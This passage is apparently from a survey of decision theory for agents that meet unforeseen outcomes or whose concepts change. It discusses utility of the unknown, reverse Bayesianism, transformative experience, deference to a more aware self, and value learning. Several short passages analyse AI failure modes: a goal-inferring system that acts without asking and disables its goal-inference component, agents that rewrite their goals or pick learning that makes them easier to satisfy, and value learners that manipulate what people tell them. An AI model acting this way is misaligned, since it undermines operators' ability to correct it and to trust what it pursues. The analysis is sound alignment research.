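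Researchers also disagree about how often different minds share concepts in practice. Wentworth and Lorell argue that they usually do, citing as evidence that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks. *An Ontology of Representations* objects that AI systems are converging on a picture of the human-scale world as it appears through human instruments and theories. If so, the evidence shows that learners with similar data form similar concepts, but we can infer little from it about an agent whose research takes it to other scales.

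### Values in a more rigid part of the mind

A goal might survive a change of model because the part of the mind that holds it changes less than the rest. In an online discussion about human values, a researcher's best guess was that the part of a person's world model that represents values has a good deal of built-in structure, and so is less flexible than most of the model. On this view, it assigns values to things in the flexible part, which would let it cope when those things change.

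Another participant had asked how the brain would mark the right variable as representing value, and what would happen if the world model had no suitable variable. The researcher admitted to having many open questions about this. The problem recurs with every change of ontology, because a fixed set of values has to be attached to whatever the new model contains. A rigid layer makes it likely that a new concept will get some value, but doesn't ensure that the value is right unless the built-in structure also specifies how to attach it.

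### Looking for the goal again in the new model

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) takes the opposite approach and lets the goal change form along with the model. It proposes an AI system whose world model is trained only to predict. One component, the "Agentometer", searches the model for the policy of a particular human, the operator. Another, the "Utiliscope", infers what the operator wants, expressed as a utility function over sequences of the model's latent states. The system then looks for actions that score highly by that function.

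The inference rests on a measure of how competent a policy $\pi$ is at pursuing a utility function $U$:

$$g(\pi, U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\big[V_U(\pi') \ge V_U(\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi'$ is a random policy and $V_U$ is expected utility. If only one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the operator, $g$ is 10. The Utiliscope weights each candidate $U$ in proportion to $2^{\,g - K(U)}$, where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. Simple goals that the operator is good at achieving therefore get more weight, and a goal that is ten bits more complex gets the same weight if its $g$ is ten higher.

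After a change of ontology, the system would rerun both components on the new model, so it would never need to translate the old goal. A commenter worried that an advanced model might stop representing the operator as an agent, in which case the Agentometer would fail to find the operator. A co-author replied that $g$ depends on how well a computation achieves goals, not on its internal structure, so it should work even in very strange ontologies.

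That answers the worry about finding the operator better than it answers a worry about the simplicity term, described in the proposal itself. A goal with a short description in familiar concepts may need a very long one in alien concepts, so a change of model could make the Utiliscope rank a different, weirder goal higher even though the operator hasn't changed. Natural latents might help by picking out objects such as humans in any good model, but the proposal leaves open how to list the computations inside a neural network, even in principle.

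Another comment concerns a system that treats its current estimate of the operator's goal as final. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to people wanting it to wirehead them, which is worth 100 if they do and −100 if they don't. Wireheading them then has an expected score of 20, and leaving them alone has an expected score of −20. Asking first and doing as they say scores only 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4, because the system still uses its current estimate to score what it does after either answer. It would go ahead without asking, and it would have a reason to switch off the Utiliscope before a better model could change the estimate.

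## Giving everything unknown a single utility

A catch-all can have a probability, but it still lacks a utility. The obvious remedy is to treat "none of the above" as one more outcome and assign it a utility. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014; journal version 2017) explains what that utility would mean and how someone's choices could reveal it. The theory describes people who suspect they are missing something but can't say what, and who may look forward to finding out or dread it.

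### Two medicines and nine states

In the paper's example, a patient chooses between two medicines for the same problem, such as high cholesterol. One has been in use for some time. Regulators have only just approved the other, which did better in tests. The patient knows of two possible results, success and failure, but either medicine might also have a long-term side effect that nobody has thought of. The symbol $x$ means "none of the above". It may stand for one undiscovered consequence, many or none, and the patient can't tell which.

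A state specifies what each medicine would lead to. Three possible results for each of two medicines make nine states. Suppose the patient is confident that the old medicine has no surprises left, and so gives zero probability to every state in which it leads to $x$:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | success | failure | success | failure | $x$ | $x$ | success | failure | $x$ |
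| New medicine | success | success | failure | failure | success | failure | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Let success be worth 1, failure 0 and the unknown consequence $u$. The old medicine succeeds in states 1, 3 and 7. The new one succeeds in states 1 and 2, and leads to the unknown in states 7 and 8. The scores are

$$\text{score(old)} = 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.65, \qquad \text{score(new)} = 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.20u = 0.55 + 0.2u$$

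so the new medicine wins only if $u$ is greater than 0.5. The score of plan L, 0.56 + 0.3$u$, has the same form, and it too becomes an ordinary number once the agent has a value for $u$.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010; published 2013) presents an earlier model without $x$, in which only states 1 to 4 exist. If the patient keeps the states' relative probabilities, they become 0.5, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.125, and each medicine scores 0.6875. The patient is indifferent between the two, however frightening an unknown side effect might be. People in this model always act as though their current list of consequences were complete. Columbus, for example, could have considered sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a new continent. After finding one, he would add it to his list and again act as though the list were complete.

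The two models make different predictions, so an observer can sometimes tell which one fits a person. The observer can offer the patient a bet that pays in states 1 and 3, where the old medicine works, or one that pays in states 1 and 2, where the new medicine works. Neither medicine has a surprise in any of these states. Each bet has a 55% chance of paying, so the patient doesn't mind which one they get. If they still care which medicine they take, they must be considering something beyond the four familiar states. The evidence is even clearer if a patient bets that the new medicine is more likely to work and then takes the old one.

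### How choices can reveal the number

Economists usually measure the utility of a consequence by offering it for certain and seeing which gambles a person would accept instead. They can't do this with $x$, because nobody could deliver it in every state. In state 1, both medicines have familiar results, so there is no unknown consequence to deliver. In states 5 to 9, something new does turn up, so a promise to deliver it, whatever it is, makes sense. An *act* is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state, and the theory therefore allows it to assign $x$ only in those five states.

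This lets an observer measure $u$ by offering the patient a choice that takes effect only if someone discovers a new consequence. The patient chooses between that consequence and a lottery that gives success with probability $\alpha$ and failure otherwise. If the patient is indifferent when $\alpha$ is 0.6, then $u$ is 0.6. The threshold of 0.5 for the new medicine therefore means that the patient should take it if they would rather have the unknown than a coin flip between success and failure. The value of $u$ can also lie outside the range from 0 to 1, because someone may expect the unknown to be better than success or worse than failure. The observer then has to put $x$ into the lottery and offer success or failure for certain.

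Karni and Vierø state seven conditions under which a person's preferences reveal such a number. Three come from standard expected utility theory: preferences form a consistent ranking, no option is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else, and mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. The patient must care only about the chance of each consequence in each state, not how a lottery produces it. If two options differ only in one state that the patient considers possible, the patient must prefer the one with the better lottery in that state. The patient must also prefer at least one option to another.

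The single value for the unknown comes from the remaining condition, *separability*. It requires that the patient's preferences about what to receive if something new turns up do not depend on what they would receive if nothing does.

People satisfy all seven conditions if and only if they rank acts by the score

$$\text{score}(f) = \sum_{s \in D} \pi(s)\,u(f(s)) + \sum_{s \in N} \pi(s)\,u^*(f(s))$$

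$f(s)$ is the consequence of act $f$ in state $s$, and $\pi(s)$ is the probability of that state. $D$ contains the states the patient can describe fully, and $N$ contains those that involve $x$. The function $u^*$ equals $u$ for every known consequence and also assigns $x$ a value, $u^*(x)$, called the *utility of the unknown*. This value is $u$ in the medicine example. Choices determine the probabilities exactly, and they determine the utilities once we fix the zero and unit of the scale.

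Unlike the zero default, this score leads to the same choice wherever the utility scale starts. Suppose $u$ is 0.6, so the new medicine wins by 0.67 to 0.65. If we subtract 1 from the values of success and failure, the patient is still indifferent between $x$ and a 60% chance of success, so the value of $x$ also falls by 1. The scores become −0.33 and −0.35, and the new medicine still wins.

Separability also rules out ignoring the unknown and renormalising. Suppose one act gives success in states 1 to 4, another gives failure in those states, and both give the unknown outcome $x$ in states 7 and 8. An agent that renormalises scores the first act at 1 and the second at 0. If a coin flip between success and failure replaces $x$, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. So the agent prefers $x$ to the coin flip in the first act and the coin flip to $x$ in the second, even though the two acts differ only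 in states 1 to 4.

Karni and Vierø argue against simply adding $x$ to the list of outcomes in the standard theory, because the theory would then require people to have preferences about receiving $x$ in every state, including those where there is nothing new to receive. The standard theory also starts from a fixed set of states, so it can't represent how likely someone thinks a discovery is, or how a discovery changes that belief.

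### After something new turns up

Suppose doctors discover a side effect. The patient can now describe it, so it joins success and failure on the list, and $x$ now means "none of these three". The nine states become sixteen. States 1 to 4 stay the same because they don't involve $x$. States 5 to 8 each split in two, depending on whether the old $x$ was this side effect or something still unknown. State 9 splits into four.

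*Reverse Bayesianism* is a rule for updating probabilities in such cases. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some possibilities and the rest gain probability in proportion. Under reverse Bayesianism, the old possibilities lose probability in proportion to make room for new ones, so their relative probabilities don't change. For example, if the total probability of states 1 to 4 falls from 0.80 to 0.70, state 1 falls from 0.40 to 0.35 and is still 8/3 times as likely as state 2. The rule doesn't determine how far the total should fall. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) characterises a similar rule for someone who samples objects and sometimes finds a new kind.

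A discovery can also change how much a person thinks is left to discover. Karni and Vierø suggest that explorers felt less ignorant as they mapped more of the Earth, whereas discovering the structure of DNA answered some questions and raised many others. Their theory allows the probability of further surprises to fall, rise or stay the same.

Discoveries often provide ordinary evidence too, which makes fixed ratios less plausible. A patient who learns about a side effect might also learn that the new medicine works less well than they thought. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) shows that the beliefs an observer measures after a discovery can reflect both the new awareness and the new evidence, so the ratios may change even if the person follows the rule. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) models growing awareness without requiring the ratios to stay fixed.

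The theory also assumes that known consequences keep their utilities, so a discovery does not change how much the patient values success relative to failure. Karni and Vierø cite two experiments on this assumption, one of which could not reject it. The other found that people's attitudes to risk changed after they had made decisions without knowing all the possibilities. The subjects may have suspected more surprises to come, in which case the experiment measured their attitude to the unknown rather than to risk.

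For an agent in an ontological crisis, the assumption is the main limitation. The theory handles expansion well, because "success" means the same thing before and after the new side effect appears. It cannot represent a discovery that makes the meaning of "success" unclear. It also doesn't help an agent that doesn't suspect anything is missing, because that agent assigns probability zero to every state with an $x$.

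### A number without a source

Karni and Vierø infer the utility of the unknown from choices that people already make. An agent's designer has the opposite problem, because the agent needs a value for $u$ before it can choose anything. If the designer sets $u$ to 0, an observer can correctly infer that value from the agent's choices, but the seven conditions allow 0.9 equally well. In the medicine example, an agent with a $u$ of 0.4 takes the old medicine and one with a $u$ of 0.6 takes the new one, and the theory counts both as rational.

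The paper interprets $u$ as a measure of the emotions that the unknown evokes, with a high value for excitement and a low one for fear. This makes sense for a patient, because dreading side effects is itself bad for them. It is less useful if the goal is something other than the agent's own feelings, such as how many patients recover. In that case $u$ should be an estimate, based on evidence, of how well the undiscovered outcomes would serve that goal.

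A single moderate utility is still better than some alternatives. Karni and Vierø contrast their theory with a 2015 model by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, which has two unforeseen consequences, one better than anything known and one worse. In that model, any act that could lead to a favourable surprise beats every act that can't lead to a surprise. With a single utility for the unknown, an agent takes the probability of a surprise into account and can decide that it is too small to justify giving up a good known result.

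### Surprises over many periods

*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to someone who makes a series of decisions and might discover something new after any of them. With two actions and one known consequence, there are 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. A standard model that also starts with 4 would have 16 after two periods and 64 after three.

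To keep the agent's reasoning manageable, Vierø assumes that it gives the same value to everything it can't currently describe, no matter when it would make the discovery. She sets this value at zero and measures known consequences relative to it, which is different from giving unknown outcomes a default score of zero on an existing scale. A patient for whom $u$ was 0.6 on the old scale would now value success at 0.4 and failure at −0.6.

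Vierø also assumes that the agent's attitude to the unknown never changes, whatever it discovers, and calls this perhaps the most controversial of her axioms. A terrible discovery might make the agent think better of what remains, because there is one fewer bad thing left to find, or worse of it, because the discovery suggests that unknown things tend to be bad. She defends the assumption by comparing discoveries to draws with replacement, where a later discovery could be just as bad as an earlier one. She adds that the agent knows nothing about how the values of undiscovered consequences are distributed.

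This defence deals with the first reaction but not the second. Drawing balls with replacement from an urn with unknown contents doesn't use up the black ones, but a run of black balls is still good evidence that the urn contains many of them. An agent that knows nothing about the distribution has the most to learn from each draw.

Using a single value can also make the agent undervalue learning. Suppose an experiment is certain to reveal a new consequence, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and the agent values the unknown at 0.5. After the experiment, it can either repeat it for the same result or take a familiar option worth 0.65. It would repeat the experiment if the result was good and take the familiar option if it was bad, so its second choice is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825 on average. But Vierø's agent can't make a plan that depends on how good the discovery is, because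 it assigns the same value to everything it can't yet describe. It expects repeating the experiment to be worth 0.5, so it plans to take the familiar option and values its second choice at 0.65.

The agent may change its plan after a discovery, but it will still think the old plan was right given what it knew at the time. Vierø applies this to asset prices. A consumer might own a share in the production of a plastic used for water bottles. Somebody could invent a new use for the plastic or find out that it is toxic. Until then, the price can reflect such events only through the single utility the consumer gives to everything unknown. Each surprise forces a correction, so prices fluctuate more than they would if the consumer had known all the possibilities from the start.

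### Different unknowns for different actions

Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, criticises giving every unknown the same value. Someone might expect pleasant surprises from using AI in radiology and nasty ones from using it in warfare. Even the side effects of medicines can be welcome. An unexpected effect of sildenafil in clinical trials led to its main use as Viagra.

Her main example is about two vaccines with identical scientific descriptions but different names. A person expects any surprise from the first to be good and any surprise from the second to be bad, so they prefer the first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second. An observer who sees no difference between the vaccines will record that this person prefers a vaccine to no vaccine and also prefers no vaccine to a vaccine. The person looks irrational only because the observer has mistakenly described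 the two vaccines as the same option.

Vierø therefore lets the utility of the unknown depend on both the act and the state. In the medicine example, the score of the new medicine becomes

$$\text{score(new)} = 0.55 + 0.1u_7 + 0.1u_8$$

where $u_7$ and $u_8$ are the values the patient expects the unknown consequence of the new medicine to have in states 7 and 8. A different medicine could have different values in the same states.

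She also gives a test for whether someone distinguishes between unknowns. The test compares two acts that have the same known consequence in every state but one, and an unknown consequence in the remaining state. If the person prefers one act to the other, they must expect the two unknowns to differ. The test can't show how many kinds of unknown the person distinguishes. A moderately bad unknown, for example, is worth the same as some lottery between the best unknown and the worst, so two kinds are enough to reproduce the choices of someone who distinguishes ten.

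This describes people more accurately but constrains them less. A patient's attitude to surprises from one medicine no longer implies anything about their attitude to surprises from another. A designer who had no good way to choose one number now has to choose one for every combination of an act and a state in which that act might lead to something new. Plan L originally lacked a value for the unknown, and it would now need its own.

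### A fixed value for a paradigm shift

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies an agent that learns by acting. The agent assigns probabilities to several causal models, each a set of equations for how some variables affect others. An action sets the values of some variables and lets the agent observe others. The agent values an action for its immediate payoff and for the information it provides, which leads to better choices later.

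In the basic version, the agent is certain that one of the models it considers is true, even if observations have proved it wrong many times. One example is a tribe that prays every morning because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun always rises after the prayer, so the tribe never sees evidence against its belief. This is a *steady state*, in which the action that looks best under the agent's current beliefs never produces an observation that would change those beliefs.

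A colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras because he expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. He has not considered that people might breed cobras to collect the money. When they do, the number of snakes goes up, the actual payoff is −5, and he has to revise his model.

If the environment involves no chance and the true model is among those the agent could come to accept, Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent always reaches a steady state, because each change of belief eliminates at least one of finitely many models. If chance is involved, the agent may never reach one. They describe an agent that is sure one of two actions succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both succeed half the time. Whichever action it repeats, it eventually concludes from the results that the other is better, so it switches between them forever.

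An agent that suspects its models are incomplete needs a further term. Let $\xi(a)$ be the agent's estimate of the chance that action $a$ will produce something none of its models can explain. Let $v^*$ be its best guess at the value of a paradigm shift, meaning a surprise that makes it abandon its current beliefs. The score of an action is then

$$\text{score}(a) = \xi(a)\,v^* + (1-\xi(a))\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{payoff} + \delta \max_{a'} \text{score}(a')\Big]$$

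The expectation covers the models the agent knows and the chance events within them, and $\delta$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent calculates the later scores with the beliefs and chances of surprise it will have by then.

The tribe shows how much depends on the two new quantities. Suppose it values a morning with prayer and sunrise at 9, expects 0 on a morning without prayer, and has a discount of 0.9. Praying forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Skipping one morning and then going back to prayer would be worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. Suppose the tribe thinks that skipping has a 10% chance of producing something inexplicable, and that praying has none. It will skip a morning if

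$$0.1v^* + 0.9 \times 81 > 90$$

which requires $v^*$ to be more than 171, almost twice the value of the best life it knows. If the chance of surprise is 50%, $v^*$ only has to be more than 99.

This improves on the model with many periods in one respect, because a good estimate of $v^*$ would count everything that follows from a paradigm shift, including the benefit of making better choices afterwards. Halpern and colleagues also let the chance of surprise differ between actions, which matters when an agent compares routine work with research.

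But $v^*$ is the same for every action, so the formula has the fault that Vierø found in the theory of 2017. An experiment that reveals a cure and an accident that reveals a new poison get the same credit if each overturns the agent's model. Halpern and colleagues remark that the unknown is attractive only when the known options are poor, which is reassuring if $v^*$ is modest. But if the tribe sets $v^*$ at 200, a paradigm shift is worth more than anything the tribe knows how to achieve. The tribe then has a reason to look for whatever is most likely to prove its model wrong, even if the discovery would do it no good.

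The paper leaves the choice of $v^*$ and $\xi$ open. The agent updates $\xi$ after each observation by a rule that the paper doesn't specify. The paper defines an *introspective steady state*, in which the agent's beliefs and its chances of surprise have both stopped changing, but proves no results about when an agent reaches one. The value of $v^*$ stays fixed, so an agent that had lived through several paradigm shifts couldn't revise it, even though it would have some evidence about what such shifts are usually worth.

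## Deferring to the agent's better-informed later self

An agent could estimate how it would value an outcome if it understood that outcome, instead of giving the unknown a fixed number. People do something like this when they ask friends who have moved abroad whether they are glad they went. L. A. Paul argues that for some of life's biggest decisions, nobody can make such an estimate rationally.

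### Choosing what you can't imagine

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then she can't tell whether she will find it joyful or frightening, or how strong the feeling will be. Paul calls such an experience *epistemically transformative*, because it teaches something a person can learn only by having it. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what it is like to be you, perhaps by replacing your core preferences.

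For most people, having a first child is both epistemically and personally transformative. Someone who decides by imagining what parenthood would be like for them therefore has no value to put into the expected-utility formula. Choosing to stay childless on this basis is no more rational, because it means comparing childlessness with the same unknown. Paul doesn't think a guess at the value becomes rational by turning out to be right.

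Decision rules designed for ignorance don't help either. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and maximax picks the one whose best outcome is best. Both work without probabilities but require the values of the outcomes, which the prospective parent lacks. Labelling the possible outcomes "wonderful" and "awful" isn't enough, because a person who hasn't had the experience doesn't know how wonderful or awful they would be.

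Several philosophers replied that rough estimates are enough. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that new experiences resemble familiar ones closely enough for people to assign probabilities to how desirable they would find the new ones. Sharadin (2015) argues that people can choose rationally if they have reasonable expectations about what an experience will be like.

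Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, concede more to Paul. They agree that the change is radical, and explain it as awareness growth that the person expects. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness they had never considered, in which they still function reasonably well, or realise that their child's sociability affects how much they enjoy other people's company. Before the birth, the parent doesn't know what the possibilities are. But Steele and Stefánsson deny that this makes a rational choice impossible.

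Economists such as Karni and Vierø can infer from people's choices what value those people give the unknown. Steele and Stefánsson accept that this won't satisfy Paul, who wants to know what reason anyone could have for assigning that value. They propose asking how someone exactly like you, except more aware, would judge the outcome.

### The formula and its conditions

They call the principle behind this *Awareness Reflection*. Let $v$ be the agent's current value function and $v_i$ one of the value functions it might have once its awareness has grown and nothing else about it has changed for the worse. For any outcome $o$ of a plan,

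$$v(o \mid v_i) = v_i(o)$$

Supposing that its more aware later self will assign the outcome a certain value, the agent should assign it the same value now.

The agent doesn't know which $v_i$ it will have, so it has to average over them. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory gives the value of an outcome as a weighted average of the values of the more specific ways it could come about:

$$v(o) = \sum_i P(v_i \mid o)\, v(o \text{ and } v_i)$$

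If the agent doesn't mind which value function it ends up with, $v(o \text{ and } v_i)$ is the same as $v(o \mid v_i)$, which by the principle is $v_i(o)$. If the outcome carries no information about which value function it will have, $P(v_i \mid o)$ is simply $P(v_i)$. The result is

$$v(o) = \sum_i P(v_i)\, v_i(o)$$

So the present value of the outcome is the probability-weighted average of the values that the agent's more aware self might give it. This holds under six conditions:

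- The agent is certain that its awareness will grow and that it will undergo no other personal change.
- It can list the value functions it might then have, exactly one of which will be its own, and give each a probability.
- All the value functions, old and new, use the same zero and the same unit.
- The agent is indifferent to which of them it ends up with.
- It expects the probabilities it gives to events, including the catch-all, to stay the same.
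- Neither the event nor the choice of plan tells it anything about which value function it will have.

Steele and Stefánsson don't list the last condition separately. The fifth condition covers the part about events if the agent also defers to its later probabilities, but no other condition on the list covers the part about the choice of plan.

Plan L meets the first condition only in part, because it has just a 30% chance of leading to the unrepresentable outcome. Steele and Stefánsson allow for this by letting the agent take the average on the supposition that its awareness does grow. Suppose it then has a 25% chance of valuing the outcome at 0.9 and a 75% chance of valuing it at 0. This gives

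$$u = 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.225, \qquad \text{score}(L) = 0.56 + 0.3 \times 0.225 = 0.6275$$

and L narrowly beats K, which scores 0.60. The agent is certain that its later self won't value the outcome at 0.225, but that is still the right figure for deciding now. L stops winning if the chance of the high value falls below about 15%.

The fifth condition matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the agent, after becoming more aware, would give the unrepresentable outcome a probability of 60% if it valued the outcome at 0.9, and 20% if it valued the outcome at 0. The average probability is still 30%. A more general version of the formula averages the product of value and probability, so the outcome contributes 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.135 to the score, twice as much as before, and L scores 0.695. If the two probabilities were 0% and 40%, the outcome would contribute nothing, and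 L would score 0.56 and lose.

### Why defer at all?

The intuitive argument for deferring is that an agent has no reason to distrust someone who shares all its beliefs and preferences and is merely aware of more. Steele and Stefánsson also give a betting argument for the corresponding principle about probabilities. In their example, you are wondering whether to go to the beach. You have thought of sunshine and cloud but suspect you have missed some other kind of weather.

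Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you will give sunshine a probability of 40% once you know what you missed. But on the supposition that this happens, you now give sunshine 60%. A bookmaker offers you three bets, each at a price you consider fair:

| Bet | Price | Pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1 if your later probability is 40% and the sun shines |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 if your later probability is not 40% |
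| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 if your later probability is 40% |

You pay 0.70 in total. If your later probability isn't 40%, you get back 0.60 and lose 0.10. If it is 40%, you get 0.20 from the third bet. The bookmaker then pays you 0.40, which you now think fair, for your promise to pay 1 if the sun shines. Your first bet covers that promise, so you have received 0.60 and again lose 0.10.

No such argument is available for preferences. Instead, Steele and Stefánsson point out that someone who wants to go to the beach now, but expects to prefer staying at home once more aware, should be willing to pay to remove the option of staying at home. Paying to remove an option isn't always foolish. A father who remembers the sleepless nights might have a vasectomy because he expects to forget them and want another child. But he is protecting himself from a later self who remembers less, while the beachgoer is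 paying to act on less information. The argument shows at most that the beachgoer's preference would be odd.

These arguments also allow the agent to leave the outcome without a value. Steele and Stefánsson note that, strictly speaking, the principle only forbids the agent from valuing the outcome more or less than its more aware self would, and an agent that assigns no value does neither. The formula is a reasonable way to score plan L, but an agent that leaves L unscored does not violate the principle.

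### Probabilities for values the agent can't yet understand

Steele and Stefánsson reply that an agent can arrive at a number like the 25% because it can predict how it will judge something without predicting what it will learn about it. A patient may have no idea what having an operation is like and still know that nine out of ten people who had it are glad they did. The agent has to predict only the number, and it can get evidence about that from others who have already been through the change. Steele and Stefánsson admit that the principle applies only when an agent actually has such predictions, which may be rare.

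Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues, including Paul, treat transformation as a matter of degree. In *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (2024), an artificial agent learns to get around a two-dimensional world and then moves to either a larger two-dimensional world or a three-dimensional one. They test whether it adapts faster than an agent whose prior knowledge has been scrambled. If it doesn't, the change counts as transformative, as the move into three dimensions does. This measures the usefulness of the agent's old strategy for reaching its goals, not of its old values. It also requires putting an agent through the change, so a planner could use the result only after trying the change on an agent similar to itself.

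The agent's own record of surprises is another source of evidence. In *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) first show that no player in their formal model can believe the statement "there is something I am unaware of", even when it is true. Players believe whatever is true in every course of the game that they consider possible, and players who are unaware of a move don't consider any course that includes it.

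A player who can't deduce the statement can still support it by induction. If they have discovered new possibilities before, they know that it was true of them then, and nothing they learn can show that it has ever been false. Other people's blind spots also support it. In an example from Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, the buyer of an asset hasn't thought of a possible lawsuit and the owner hasn't thought of a possible innovation, so each expects to gain at the other's expense. If either noticed the other's blind spot and inferred that they might have one too, they could adopt a rule against trades where the other side may know something that would make them lose.

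An agent that took this reasoning too far would be unable to act. Grant and Quiggin suggest that the agent treat itself as fully aware whenever the rest of its problem is simple enough, which becomes more likely as the problem nears its end. They also warn that induction can support conflicting conclusions, as when two rules of thumb predict different winners of the same presidential election.

The agent also needs to estimate how good surprises will be, not only whether they will happen. Steele and Stefánsson say that Grant and Quiggin's work on the environment assumes something like Murphy's law, on which the unexpected is always bad. They recommend narrower comparisons. Surprises after a career change, for example, may be moderately good about as often as moderately bad. Grant and Quiggin do treat research as a case where unforeseen possibilities are desirable.

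The agent could get its 25% this way if, say, 5 out of 20 surprises in similar research were worth about 0.9 and the rest were worth nothing. But the result depends on which projects the agent uses for comparison. If only 2 out of 20 surprises in a different set were good, $u$ would be 0.09 and L would lose with a score of 0.587.

This method still seems better than assigning a single number to everything unknown, because the agent can base its estimate on evidence and revise it. Like the single number, it works best for expansion. If some past surprises changed what the goal meant, the record mixes evaluations made under different goals, and their average has no clear meaning.

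### Which changes only make an agent more aware

An agent shouldn't defer to a later self that has taken a mind-altering drug, however many new possibilities it has become aware of. Steele and Stefánsson call such disturbances *epistemic interferences* and exclude them. They argue elsewhere in the book that no general rule limits how far an agent's beliefs may reasonably move when its awareness grows, so the agent has to identify an interference by the process that produced the change rather than by the size of the change.

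Personal transformation is harder to classify because it might make you wiser, or it might in effect replace you with someone else. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you should defer only to the later selves you consider more enlightened. You take your average supposing that your awareness grows in an orderly way, even if you think this unlikely.

Deferring to a better-informed later self is sensible for a person who can recognise enlightenment. But Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* takes an agent's basic values as given. The more aware self shares the present self's basic values, so it can disagree only because it is aware of more things that those values apply to, as when a tenant learns that the landlord might sell the flat. If the agent's goal concept has broken down, it isn't clear what having the same values would mean, so there is no obvious candidate for the self that is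 "exactly like the agent except more aware".

### A later self that is easier to please

Deferring to a later self has the same problem as scoring plans by a later goal. Everitt and colleagues' chess agent could rewrite its later goal to make it easy to satisfy, and an agent that defers to its later self could get the same result by learning.

Suppose an agent wants to make diamonds, and plan L might lead it to a new theory of matter under which it would care about carbon in general. Carbon is far more common than diamond, so the later self would give almost any outcome the top value of 1. If the agent expects this, $u$ is 1 and L gets its maximum score of 0.86, even if the outcome contains no diamonds.

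The agent could defer to its later self only when the change in its concepts was enlightening. This restriction would exclude a new concept that came from a drug, a hacked memory or a con artist, because the agent can recognise those processes without knowing which concept is right. But the agent might reach the new concept through careful experiments and valid reasoning. Suppose it learns that diamond and graphite are both carbon, and replaces its concept of diamond with carbon. That would be a mistake if the designers wanted gemstones, and possibly an insight if they wanted a store of carbon. A test of the process can't distinguish these cases, and a test that could would have to include part of the answer to which concept is right.

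Constantin's condition is that a new goal should agree with the old one about familiar outcomes. If the agent already knows graphite and doesn't value it, this rules out a later self that values a lump of graphite as highly as a diamond. But the condition doesn't determine $u$.

Even a good filter would let the agent choose among the changes that pass it. For example, ten research programmes might leave the world in the same condition but give the agent slightly different concepts, so that its later selves would value that condition at anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If all ten count as enlightening, an agent that defers to its later self will choose the one that leads to 0.9, even though the world is no better.

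The sixth condition rules this out. It requires that the choice of plan not affect the probabilities of the value functions, so the agent has to judge all ten programmes by the same average, and no programme gains by producing a later self that scores generously. The condition does this without settling which concept is right. However, plans that lead to learning often affect what the agent will come to value, so the agent can't assume that the condition holds, and it needs a standard that its own choices can't change.

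### Agents that are uncertain about their own goal

Daniel Dewey's value learners, which he described in 2011 in *Learning What to Value*, come close to having such a standard. LessWrong's *Value Learning* summarises the proposal as an agent comparable to AIXI that considers all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. The score of a plan is

$$\text{score}(p) = \sum_h P(h \mid p) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

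where $h$ is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function given that history.

Suppose a drone has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether its owner is at home or at work. It gives each possibility 50%, and checking lowers its score by 0.1. If it scored every future by its present mixture of goals, delivering to either place would be worth 0.5, and checking first would only reduce that to 0.4. Dewey's formula scores each future by the drone's probabilities at the end of that future. Checking and then delivering to the right place is therefore worth 0.9, so the drone checks first.

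Dewey's approach resembles Awareness Reflection, since both average over possible valuations and give weight to what the agent will learn. But Dewey's agent defers to a rule, $P(U \mid h)$, which its designers fix in advance, rather than to what its later self thinks. Rewriting its own memory wouldn't change what the rule implies. The inner sum is a fixed function of the history, so the agent is in effect an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a complicated utility function.

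If the rule also treats the right utility function as a fact that plans can reveal but not alter, the agent can't expect any plan to make a convenient utility function more probable. A book that would persuade the agent of anything provides no evidence, so the rule should ignore it. The ten research programmes would then get the same score.

Such a rule is difficult to write. If the probabilities depend on what people tell the agent, and the rule treats their statements as true, the agent gains by influencing what they say. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when agents that learn their values have a motive to steer that learning, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. Approximations also cause problems. For example, an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead may try to restrict its later choices, because its later self will consider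 a different stretch of the future.

Formally, Dewey's agents also never meet an unrepresentable outcome, because every candidate utility function already assigns a value to every history of actions and observations. The agent may be unsure which candidate is right, but it has all of them from the start. For plan L, someone would have to include a utility function that values the new outcome correctly before anyone had the concepts to describe that outcome, along with a rule for later recognising that function as the right one.

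### When it pays to find out first

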